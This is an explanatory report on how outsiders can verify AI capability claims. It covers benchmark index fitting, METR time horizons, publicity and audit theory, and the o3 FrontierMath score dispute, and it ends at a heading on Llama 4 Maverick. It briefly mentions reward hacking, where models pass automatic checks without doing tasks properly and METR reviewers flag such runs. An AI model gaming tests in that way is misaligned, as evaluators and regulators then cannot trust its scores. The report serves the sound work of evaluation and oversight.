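# Public verification of inferred AI capability assessments

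## What an inferred capability assessment is

An AI capability assessment is a statement of what an AI system can or cannot do, with the evidence and reasoning behind it. AI companies publish these assessments when they release a model, and research groups and government laboratories produce their own. The assessments matter because some laws and company safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger duties such as tighter security or a report to a regulator. A developer's conclusion that its model has not reached a threshold is called a rule-out, and if it is mistaken, the duties are not triggered when they should be.

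An inferred capability assessment is a conclusion about what an AI model can do that goes beyond what anyone observed. Assessors draw the conclusion from test scores, staff surveys, training compute (the amount of calculation that went into building the model) or past trends, using a statistical model or expert judgment. Most capability assessments are of this kind, but some only record an event. For example, if a model has produced a correct proof of a theorem, anyone who can follow the proof can confirm that the model was able to prove it. With an inferred assessment, the company often holds the underlying data, so it is unclear whether an outsider can check the conclusion at all, and what they would need to see to try.

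### Why ability has to be inferred

Evaluators cannot observe a capability directly, so they infer it from behaviour, such as how many questions a model answers correctly under certain conditions. Their standard instrument is the benchmark, a set of test data with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition in which researchers conceptualise a benchmark "as representing one or more specific tasks or related capabilities". This assumes that a few hundred questions can stand in for all the others that nobody asked, but Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* points out that average accuracy on a benchmark reveals little about how a model's abilities generalise beyond it. Psychologists had the same difficulty with exams and came to treat ability as a latent variable, which statisticians estimate from many answers while allowing for how hard each question was.

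Success is also more conclusive than failure. One successful run can show that a model is able to solve a problem, provided it had not memorised the answer or tricked the scoring program. A failed run may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluator gave it a poor prompt, no tools or too little time. Every rule-out claims that a model cannot do something, so it needs an argument that more effort by the evaluator would not have changed the result.

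### From a model to a claim

An inferred capability assessment starts with a particular model, and a product name isn't specific enough to identify it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5 at medium and at high reasoning effort as separate entries with separate scores. Anyone who repeats a test on a different version or at a different setting is therefore not testing the same thing.

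Test conditions also affect the result. They include elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that evaluators use to get a model's best performance. Elicitation can change a score by far more than the gap between successive models. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American mathematics competition, without extended reasoning, and 78% when allowed 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 29% and 71% under the same two conditions. The reasoning allowance added 42 points to each model's score, six times the seven-point gap between the models.

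The scores obtained under these conditions usually reflect human decisions, even though they look like raw data. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes its process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff first adjust the set-up on a small group of development tasks, then start six runs on each task in the main test. Software and staff flag runs for possible reward hacking, where a model passes the automatic check without doing the task properly, and human reviewers decide which flagged runs to re-score.

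An assessor interprets test scores statistically, perhaps by fitting a curve, or by judgment, perhaps by asking a panel, and then puts the result into words. The wording is often broader than the test. METR cautions that a model with a "two-hour time horizon" on its mostly software-related tasks cannot necessarily do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours. Its November 2026 results support this caution. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

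### The Epoch Capabilities Index, worked by hand

The statistical step is easiest to follow in a case small enough for a pocket calculator. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single scale of general ability for AI models, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They wanted to compare models that had sat different tests, including old tests on which every recent model gets nearly full marks. Their solution places models and benchmarks on the same scale:

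$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m - D_b]), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *C* is the ability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the expected score rises as ability increases. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 35 index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

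Ho and colleagues estimated all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used least squares, which searches for the values whose predicted scores are closest to the real ones, and added a small penalty on extreme values.

A toy version needs only two models and two benchmarks. The scores in the table come from an earlier snapshot of Epoch AI's data. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. The last three columns show the results of the fit.

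| Benchmark | GPT-5 (medium) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Slope | Difficulty | Difficulty in index points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 0.87 | 0.07 | 1 (fixed) | 0 (fixed) | 141.5 |
| FrontierMath | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 3.31 | 156.3 |

Rearranging the formula gives ln(*s*/(1−*s*)) = α(*C*−*D*), where *s* is the score and the left-hand side is its log-odds. There are six unknowns (two abilities, two difficulties, two slopes) but only four scores. Two of the unknowns can be set by convention, because predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every ability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by a positive number and divide the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one benchmark's slope at 1 and its difficulty at 0. If that benchmark is OTIS Mock AIME, four unknowns remain, and they can be calculated from the four scores.

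GPT-5's ability is then its log-odds on OTIS Mock AIME, ln(0.87/0.13) = 1.90. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is ln(0.07/0.93) = −2.59, a gap of 4.49. On FrontierMath their log-odds are −1.10 and −4.60, a gap of 3.50, so the benchmark's slope is 3.50/4.49 = 0.78. Putting GPT-5's result into the formula, 0.78 × (1.90 − *D*) = −1.10, gives a difficulty of 3.31. Epoch AI sets its published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit of the toy scale therefore equals 20/4.49 = 4.46 index points, and the last column uses this conversion.

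The fit is perfect but uninformative, because four adjustable numbers can match almost any four scores. Adding a third model provides a real test. Grok 4 scored 0.84 on OTIS Mock AIME and 0.12 on FrontierMath in the same data. Given the slopes and difficulties above, the first score implies an index value of 148.9 and the second implies 144.9. No single ability produces both scores, so the fit can only be approximate. Epoch AI's value for Grok 4 in that snapshot, from a fit to 1,123 results, was 145.9.

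The misfit comes from the assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and adopt it for simplicity. The simplification is harmless for some claims but not for others. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone.

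To repeat the toy fit, an outsider needs the four scores, the exact model versions and settings behind them, the formula, and the convention that fixes the scale. Repeating the real index also requires the rules for admitting models and handling extreme scores, and the details of the fitting method. These can affect the result considerably. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.01 on FrontierMath is rounded, and true values between 0.005 and 0.015 would put the toy slope anywhere from 0.93 down to 0.69. To limit this sensitivity, Epoch AI admits a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, and neither of Claude's scores in the table is in that range.

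Perfect scores also cause a problem, because the log-odds of 1 are infinite. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability, and first clips every score to between 0.001 and 0.999. Tim H, an outside analyst, found that the choice of limits affects the results (*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, 2026). In the toy case, replacing a perfect score on OTIS Mock AIME with 0.999 rather than 0.99 raises the implied ability by about ten index points, though in the full fit a model's other scores would limit the increase.

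An outsider could make that criticism because the inputs to the calculation are open. Ho and colleagues released their code, Epoch AI publishes the scores, and the least-squares version runs in seconds. The scores themselves are harder to check. Epoch AI's data file labels the FrontierMath problems as private, so anyone can redo the arithmetic on GPT-5's 0.25, but few people can set GPT-5 the exam. Other scores come from developers' own reports. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may have picked the flattering ones, and it runs tests of its own and collects results from independent leaderboards to limit the damage. (Anthropic's in-house version of the index comes up in a later section.)

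Analysts also use index values as data for further inferences, such as whether AI progress has sped up. An outsider checking such a claim would need to repeat both the fit that produced the index and the fit used to detect the speed-up. Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated data that contained no speed-up, and it wrongly detected one in 38% of cases on average. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of progress, including the index. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three measures and none in the fourth, but could not determine a growth rate because several curves fitted about equally well.

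### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the task-completion time horizon, is calculated from a similar curve. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the time people needed increases. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model's fitted chance of success is 50%.

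METR (2026) writes the curve as σ(β[log *h* − log *t*]), where *h* is the horizon, which replaces ability, *t* is the human time for the task, which replaces difficulty, and β is a slope. The horizon averages over very uneven performance. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

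The estimate becomes less precise as models approach the end of the task list. In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, lowered this to 7 hours 11 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

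Outsiders have used the analysis code and run results that METR publishes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reproduced METR's time horizon chart and then fitted a more flexible curve that predicts held-out results better. In their fit, 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human times. The doubling rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check did not test for one possible bias, that METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, because doing so requires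 data that the author had to request from METR.

### Checking a claim

All of this outside work is verification, which means checking whether the evidence supports a claim someone has already made. Evaluation means finding out what a system can do. METR evaluated Opus 4.6 by running it on tasks, and a statistician who checks whether "twelve hours" follows from those runs is verifying METR's claim. People might learn a lot about Opus 4.6 from a new evaluation on different tasks without checking that claim. A claim may also be true even if nobody can verify it.

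One way to verify is replication, in which an outsider repeats the test and compares the results. In a review, the outsider examines the developer's evidence and reasoning without repeating the tests. Nguyen and Fithian's work counts as review because they did not rerun any model on the tasks. In attestation, a trusted person or device vouches for a fact that the audience cannot check itself. When Opus 4.6 did remarkably well on several of METR's public tasks, METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them, and Anthropic said no. This attestation is weak because Anthropic was vouching for itself.

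Which of these is possible depends on who is checking. Members of the public need no permission and can publish what they find, but they can use only what is already open. A third party, meaning an outside evaluator or auditor that is neither the developer nor the state, may see confidential material if the developer allows it, often with limits on what it may say afterwards. A regulator can have the legal power to demand evidence and a legal duty to keep it secret. When a third party or a regulator reviews evidence in private and publishes only a verdict, everyone else receives an attestation, however thorough the review was.

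A checker's access matters as much as their standing. With black-box access, a checker can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which is enough to replicate a score if the test and its settings are available. With white-box access, the checker can inspect or modify the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity. This helps most with rule-outs, because the checker can retrain the model on a task it failed and see whether better elicitation would have led to success.

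Outside-the-box access covers the documents, data, code, internal results and staff around the model. METR's question about training data calls for this kind of access, because a search of Anthropic's training data might settle it but no number of queries to Opus 4.6 could. Evaluators would also need it to find out whether a developer ran ten tests and reported only the best three. Evaluators have secrets to protect too, and METR will run its private tasks on an open-source model only through a provider that retains no data.

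## What publicity, accountability and audit practice demand

Developers, evaluators and regulators all have reasons to keep some evidence about AI models secret. How much secrecy is acceptable depends on what everyone else is entitled to know, a question that long predates AI. Political philosophers discuss it as publicity, the requirement that everyone whom a rule concerns can know the rule and know whether people comply with it. Scholars of government have studied how to hold powerful organisations to account, and accountants have long checked claims for people who cannot see the financial records.

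### Publicity

In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) calls a society well-ordered if everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them, and if its basic institutions "generally satisfy and are generally known to satisfy these principles". A country with flawless courts would therefore fall short if its citizens could not know that the courts were flawless. Rawls similarly assumes that anyone who takes part in an institution such as a parliament or a market "knows what the rules demand of him and of the others", and knows that the others know it too. People can then form reliable expectations of one another.

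Rawls had constitutions and economic systems in mind, which are much larger than a safety threshold for AI models, but he also discusses smaller bodies. He allows the members of one part of an institution to have rules that only they know, as long as the rules serve generally accepted ends and nobody else suffers from them. A software company's rules for reviewing code would usually qualify. The exception does not cover its rule about when a model is too dangerous to release. That rule also serves an accepted end, but strangers may come to harm if the company sets the threshold badly or misjudges which side of it a model is on.

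Andrew Williams sharpened the condition in "Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity" (1998), so that people must be able to know whether a rule applies, what in particular it requires, and how far others comply with it. He was arguing against G. A. Cohen, who held that in a just society talented people would choose their work partly with the worst-off in mind, and would not hold out for the highest pay. Williams objected that nobody could tell whether a given person was living up to this, because they would have to know which of the jobs open to her would help the worst-off most, and how far she could reasonably put her own interests first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity quotes his complaint that we would "lack a sufficiently precise public standard" for criticising each other. The entry adds that a rule can leave people unsure what to do either because it is too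 vague to give a clear instruction, or because it is clear but depends on facts they cannot find out.

Suppose a law or company policy contains the rule "do not deploy above threshold X". Whether the rule applies depends on which companies it covers and whether use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. What it requires depends on X. If X is "able to give a novice substantial help in building a biological weapon", two honest engineers can disagree about whether a model has reached it, but if X is a score of 60% on a named test, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts, they can run the test to find out. Compliance is harder to see from outside, because everyone can see that a company has released a model to the public, but the company judged from its own evidence whether the model was above X.

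The definite version of X has a drawback, because a score of 60% is only a proxy for the danger that people care about. A harmless model could pass the test, and a dangerous one could fail it. Rawls accepted a similar trade-off. His principles govern the distribution of rights, opportunities and income rather than well-being, partly because nobody can measure well-being accurately enough for citizens to apply a principle about it. Legislators who set a threshold in terms of training compute also choose something that people can measure, at the risk that it won't stay close to what they wanted to regulate.

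Cohen replied to Williams in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008). He points out that during the Second World War the British expected everyone to "do his bit". Nobody could have stated exactly how much sacrifice that meant, and some people "couldn't even themselves tell" whether they were making enough. It was still a demand of justice, and people could meet it by honest effort. Cohen makes the same point about housework. A wife may have no way to check whether her husband's back hurts too much for him to wash up, but he is still obliged to do his share.

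This seems right about a developer's duty. A company that knows its model is above X and releases it anyway has broken the rule, even if no outsider could ever find out. But the wartime example depends on large numbers of people. When millions contribute, a few shirkers do little damage, and it is enough to know that most people are doing their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry also takes the requirement of verifiable compliance to be about people in general. We can tell from the state of the streets whether people generally drop litter, without watching anyone in particular. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, however, and one release could do the harm the rule is meant to prevent, so knowing the industry's average level of compliance would give little reassurance.

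Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Rescuing Justice and Equality* describes how Cohen rejects publicity as something to look for in principles of justice. But he distinguishes those principles from "rules of regulation", which people adopt for practical purposes, and Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Constructivism (Chapter 7)* (2009) notes that he accepts publicity as a proper consideration in choosing such rules. "Do not deploy above threshold X" is a rule of regulation, so Williams and Cohen need not disagree about it. Whoever writes the rule has good reason to choose one that others can check, though the developer has to obey it either way.

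Defenders of publicity can also reply to Cohen that good faith may be enough when a rule requires little of people compared with the benefit it brings, but that people who must make large sacrifices have a stronger claim to know where their duty ends and whether others are doing theirs. Otherwise some will give more than their share while others exploit them. Holding back a finished model could cost a company a great deal of money and hand its customers to a competitor, so a company that complies has reason to want proof that its rivals comply too. Missing proof would not by itself entitle the company to ignore the rule. Lister (2019), in *Publicity, Reciprocity, and Incentives*, argues that some duties of justice bind us only if others reciprocate, but that others do not depend on reciprocity because we owe them to third parties. A company seems to owe the duty not to release a dangerous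 model to the people the model might harm, so a rival's cheating would not excuse the company from it.

None of this requires anyone to publish everything. Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not survive being made public. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry points out that the result of this test depends on how generally the principle is stated. Police who announce the date of a raid will catch nobody, but they can openly defend a policy of keeping raid dates secret. Evaluators can likewise be open about keeping their test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But a company could hardly announce that it publishes only the tests on which its models look safe. The entry questions whether Kant's test can settle what is just, since nobody has fixed the right level of generality. A clever company could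 probably find a respectable-sounding description of selective reporting. The test still helps reveal secrecy that works only as long as people are unaware of it.

### Accountability

Publicity concerns what people can know, while accountability also concerns what they can do about it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, which may have consequences for the actor. For example, a minister answers to parliament.

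When an AI company publishes a safety report with a new model, it explains its conduct, but readers cannot require it to answer questions. Even an expert evaluator may lack that power. METR could ask Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6's training data, but it had no legal means to demand the data or punish a false reply. Bovens's definition also leaves open who the forum is. In the chapter *Public Accountability*, he observes that it may be a person or an agency, or for devout Christians even God or their conscience. A company that answers to its own safety committee is accountable in this broad sense, but the public is not the forum.

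Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, examine how the public can be the forum for accountability when government offices hand decisions over to software. They stress that accountability requires one party who is able and willing to give reasons for a decision and another who is entitled to ask for them.

The first party can be honest and still fail to do its part. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public servant who ranks job applicants with software that does not work for that kind of job, and who has not been trained well enough to know this. She truthfully explains that she used the software because it seemed the fairest and most accurate method in the time she had, but no reasonable person would accept that as an adequate reason. A company official who reports a benchmark score in good faith, without knowing that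 the evaluators gave the model no tools, is in much the same position. An outsider would need the right to question the people who ran the test, not only the official.

Loi and Spielkamp distinguish direct public accountability, where an organisation discloses information to the public, from indirect public accountability, where it discloses the information to auditors. Company accounts are the standard example of indirect accountability. Few shareholders see an invoice, but the law requires an audit, the auditor can see the invoices, and a court can punish a company that lies to the auditor.

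For such an arrangement to count as public, the auditor must have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. For public bodies, this right must come from law made by an elected legislature. Someone acting for the public, not necessarily the auditor, must be able to impose penalties. Auditors must also face consequences for their own failures, or they too become unaccountable. Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge that these conditions don't guarantee success, writing in a footnote on financial audit that "these systems often fail, sometimes spectacularly". They also studied the 16 ethics guidelines most directly connected with the public sector, out of 172 in AlgorithmWatch's inventory, and found little awareness that direct and indirect accountability rest on different rights.

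A private company may also voluntarily hire an auditor by contract. Loi and Spielkamp accept this as a form of accountability only if the company's reputation really depends on how well it controls its work, since the public's only sanction is to stop trusting the company or buying from it. An outside evaluator invited by an AI developer has only the rights in its contract, which the developer can decline to renew. Even if the evaluator does excellent work, the public has no rights under the arrangement and no say in whether it continues.

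How strong a claim the public has depends on why accountability matters. Some reasons are practical. Exposure may deter misconduct, outside experts may find faults, and customers may choose more wisely. Loi and Spielkamp note that evidence could undermine any of these reasons, and that a small, selected group of experts may find faults as well as the whole public would. They also give a democratic reason that does not depend on results. A software company's chief executive might make better decisions for citizens than their government does. If the company's software quietly imposed her decisions, the citizens would be better off but would no longer govern themselves. Because AI developers are private companies, this argument does not automatically apply to everything they claim about their models. But it does apply when a legislature lets a company's own rule-out determine whether safety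 duties take effect, because the company is then making part of a public decision.

Direct accountability can fail even when a company publishes a great deal. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her BBC lectures *A Question of Trust* (2002) that openness removes secrecy but not necessarily deception, which is what damages trust. People place their trust well when they can check what they are told and ask further questions, and a mass of material they cannot assess does not let them do this. A safety report could print hundreds of scores and still leave readers unable to judge whether better prompts would have raised them.

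O'Neill's argument counts against disclosure that nobody can use, but it isn't a reason to disclose less. Although hardly anyone can assess METR's run data, two statisticians did, and they published their findings for others to dispute. General readers benefit from material that only specialists can follow, as long as some specialists are free to examine it and disagree in public. Where the material has to stay confidential, someone else must assess it.

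### Audit

Auditors check claims on other people's behalf. They start from an assertion, which is a claim that someone else has made and is responsible for. A company's managers make many assertions at once when they sign a set of accounts, and auditors test them separately. The table lists four of the standard assertions and their counterparts in a rule-out.

| Assertion | In a company's accounts | In a rule-out |
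| --- | --- | --- |
| Existence | The goods listed as stock are in the warehouse | The tests took place, on the model that the company is releasing |
| Completeness | The accounts include every debt | The report includes every relevant test, even those with unwelcome results |
| Accuracy | The figures match the invoices | The scores match the records of the runs |
| Valuation | The stock is worth the stated amount | The scores justify the conclusion about the threshold |

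Auditors then need criteria against which to judge the assertion. For company accounts, these are accounting standards, which the audited company did not write. The international rules for assurance work require criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Neutrality is difficult with AI models because a developer that writes its own safety policy decides what the threshold means and often chooses the tests as well. An auditor can confirm that a model is below the developer's threshold without judging whether the threshold is set at the right level, and the audit report should make clear which of the two the auditor assessed.

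The evidence has to be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is reliable and relevant to the assertion. Suppose evaluators want to rule out a capability, and the model fails all 30 independent attempts at a task. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. This drops below 5% once *p* is greater than about 0.095, so we can be fairly confident that the model succeeds less than one time in ten. After 300 straight failures, the limit would be about 1%. Whether that is sufficient depends on the threat, because someone with a 1% chance per attempt would almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand attempts. If the evaluators used a poor prompt, even 3,000 more failures would not be appropriate evidence of what the model can do.

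Auditors distinguish two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, they collect enough evidence to state an opinion in positive terms, for example that the accounts give a fair picture. This gives high confidence but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, they do less work, mostly asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of place, and they conclude only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the assertion is wrong. If auditors cannot get the evidence they need, they can qualify their opinion or refuse to give one. This report later describes the AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for AI audits, and the access each level needs.

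Limited assurance is especially easy to misread when the assertion rules out an ability. An evaluator who spends a week with a model and finds no sign of a dangerous ability can truthfully write that nothing came to light, but many readers will take this to mean that the model lacks the ability. A positive opinion to that effect would require a determined search, which is much more work.

All of this assumes that the auditor is independent. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide an audit into developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it, and a conflict of interest can affect any stage. They cite a field experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit whatever the true level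 was. For some factories, the experiment instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their factories cut pollution.

Stein and colleagues also compared nine auditing regimes for high-risk industries, mainly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where possible harm to outsiders was severe, risks were uncertain, information was sensitive and claims were expensive to verify. In aviation, government staff are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the government judges the auditors. The comparison does not measure which regimes work best, so it cannot show that aviation's approach would succeed with AI models. It does show that several industries have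 given outsiders access to their secrets.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, doubts that audits achieve as much as people suppose. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described how auditing spread through British hospitals, schools and universities in the 1980s and 1990s. Auditors often examined an organisation's own systems for controlling teaching or medical care rather than the teaching or care itself, and organisations learned to produce the paperwork that auditors wanted to see. The audits then reassured outsiders but gave them little information about the quality of the work. An auditor of an AI developer could easily do the same, confirming that the developer has a safety policy, that the right committee met and that the right person signed the form, without anyone examining whether the model has the dangerous capability.

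Auditors can reasonably answer Power that nobody can check every transaction in a large company, so they test whether the controls work and then examine a sample of transactions directly. They promise reasonable assurance, not certainty, and state in writing what they have and have not covered. In many countries an inspectorate also reviews their files. But this answers Power only if the direct examination and the inspections happen. The Gujarat experiment supports both sides, since the old audits were close to the ritual Power described, but auditing improved after the researchers changed who paid the auditors and had someone repeat the measurements. For a rule-out, the equivalent would be an auditor who reruns some of the dangerous-capability tests and someone else who can inspect the auditor's work.

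### The five checks

These arguments lead to five questions that anyone can ask about a capability assessment:

1. A testable claim: is the claim definite enough to be wrong?
2. Reachable evidence: can the checker reach the evidence?
3. A repeatable inference: can the checker repeat the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion?
4. Confirmed identity and completeness: can the checker confirm that the developer tested the right model and withheld nothing material?
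5. Freedom to report: may the checker report freely, and to whom?

The answers can differ for a member of the public, a third party and a regulator, so it is always necessary to say who is checking.

The need for a testable claim comes from Williams, who wanted people to know what a rule specifically requires, and from the auditors, who insist on criteria. "Our model does not meaningfully increase risk" is hard to refute, because the company can decide afterwards what it meant by "meaningfully". A testable version would name the model, the task, the conditions and the result that would count against the claim, and the company would commit to these before running the test. Forecasts and expert judgments can also be testable if they come with a probability and a date.

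Evidence is reachable for the public if it is open, and for an auditor or regulator if they can obtain it. Loi and Spielkamp add that it matters whether the checker has a right to the evidence or depends on the developer's goodwill. A developer may share evidence freely for a model that did well on its tests but share less for the next one. The evidence must also be relevant to the claim. For example, meeting minutes are not appropriate evidence for judging a score, even if an auditor has unlimited access to them.

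Repeating the inference corresponds to the valuation assertion in an audit. O'Neill's readers cannot do this when they receive documents they have no means of assessing. The Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to check in this way than a panel's judgment, because its scores and code are open. A checker can give the same material to a second panel, but if that panel disagrees, it may be impossible to say where the first one went wrong. It helps if the panellists have written down their reasons.

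Identity and completeness combine the existence and completeness assertions. Completeness is harder to confirm because the documents a checker receives cannot prove that no others exist. Financial auditors therefore look for missing debts by starting with evidence from outside the accounts, such as a supplier's statement or a later bank payment, and checking whether the matching debt appears in the accounts. A checker of AI tests could start from the developer's computing logs, list every evaluation run on the model, and see which are missing from the report. This requires outside-the-box access. If the logs also record which version of the model each evaluation ran on, they can help confirm the model's identity.

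Bovens's forum cannot judge what it never hears, so the checker must be free to report. It matters whether the developer can veto, delay or edit the report, and whether the checker may at least say that something is missing. It also matters who receives it. A regulator can act on a confidential report, while the public can usually act only on what someone publishes. (The argument that evaluators should publish their underlying evidence belongs to a later case.)

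Publishing more does not always improve the assessment, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes research on central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008), which found that experts with careers to think about were less likely to voice dissent when they knew the record of their meetings would become public. Employees who judge whether their company's model is dangerous also have careers to think about. A company could publish all their answers and reasons, but give their names only to an auditor.

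## Benchmark scores that outsiders re-ran

A benchmark score for a model that anyone can query is the easiest capability assessment to check. The developer has named the test and published a score, so an outsider can pay for access to the model, run the same questions and compare the results. If the scores differ, it can be hard to say why. The developer may have used another version of the model, given it more computing time per question, or used different questions. Two disputes from 2024 and 2025 were about these details. Today's models are far stronger, but developers and outsiders still disagree about scores for much the same reasons.

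### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said in a livestream that every model then on offer solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. He said, as quoted by BusinessGhana, that OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computation while answering. The public could not yet use o3, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

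A month later, Fortune (2025) reported on a row over OpenAI's part in creating the benchmark. Epoch AI gave its account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could read the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising, for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

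Critics worried about contamination, where a model's training data includes the test questions or their answers, so the model can score well by recall. Epoch AI replied, in a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. That promise came from the company with the most to gain from a high score. OpenAI could have kept its word and still benefited, for example by choosing the version of o3 that did best on problems whose answers it had. No evidence has come out that it did so.

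OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its own result on 18 April. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) puts that result at about 10%. The table shows what each organisation ran, as far as outsiders know.

| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Pre-release version | Version on sale |
| Computing effort | "Aggressive", details unpublished | Epoch AI's standard limits |
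| Questions | Probably the 180 in the set at the time | 290 |
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |

In the notes to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI suggests that such gaps could arise because OpenAI used a more powerful harness (the software that gives a model tools and manages its memory), more computing, or a different set of problems. The different problem set probably doesn't fully explain the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved, while 10% on 290 means 29. Suppose the larger set kept all the earlier problems except ten that Epoch AI had made public. Even if all 29 solved problems came from the earlier set, and o3 could also solve the ten public ones, it would have solved only 39 of the original 180, or 22%.

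The version of the model and the amount of compute it used probably mattered more. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes puzzle tests for AI, had tested both versions of o3 on its ARC-AGI-1 benchmark. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with far more, while the released version scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model and that customers could not buy as much test-time compute as the December version had used.

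ARC Prize also tried the released o3 at high effort, but the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, or about 30 puzzles, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. The 82% is close to the December result, but the puzzles it finished early tended to be easier. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had already pointed out that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and the smaller o3-mini each contained two scores, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. Epoch AI's re-run agreed with the lower score. Glazer wrote that "we don't actually know what the higher scores mean", and guessed that they came from some mixture of extreme amounts of computing, tools, and majority voting, where the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. He was fairly sure the public could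 not get such performance.

The re-run showed that customers could expect o3 to score 10%, but it did not disprove the 25%, which OpenAI had claimed as the best result from a version it never sold. The 25% would have mattered more to anyone judging how close OpenAI was to a capability threshold in December 2024, and only OpenAI could check it.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

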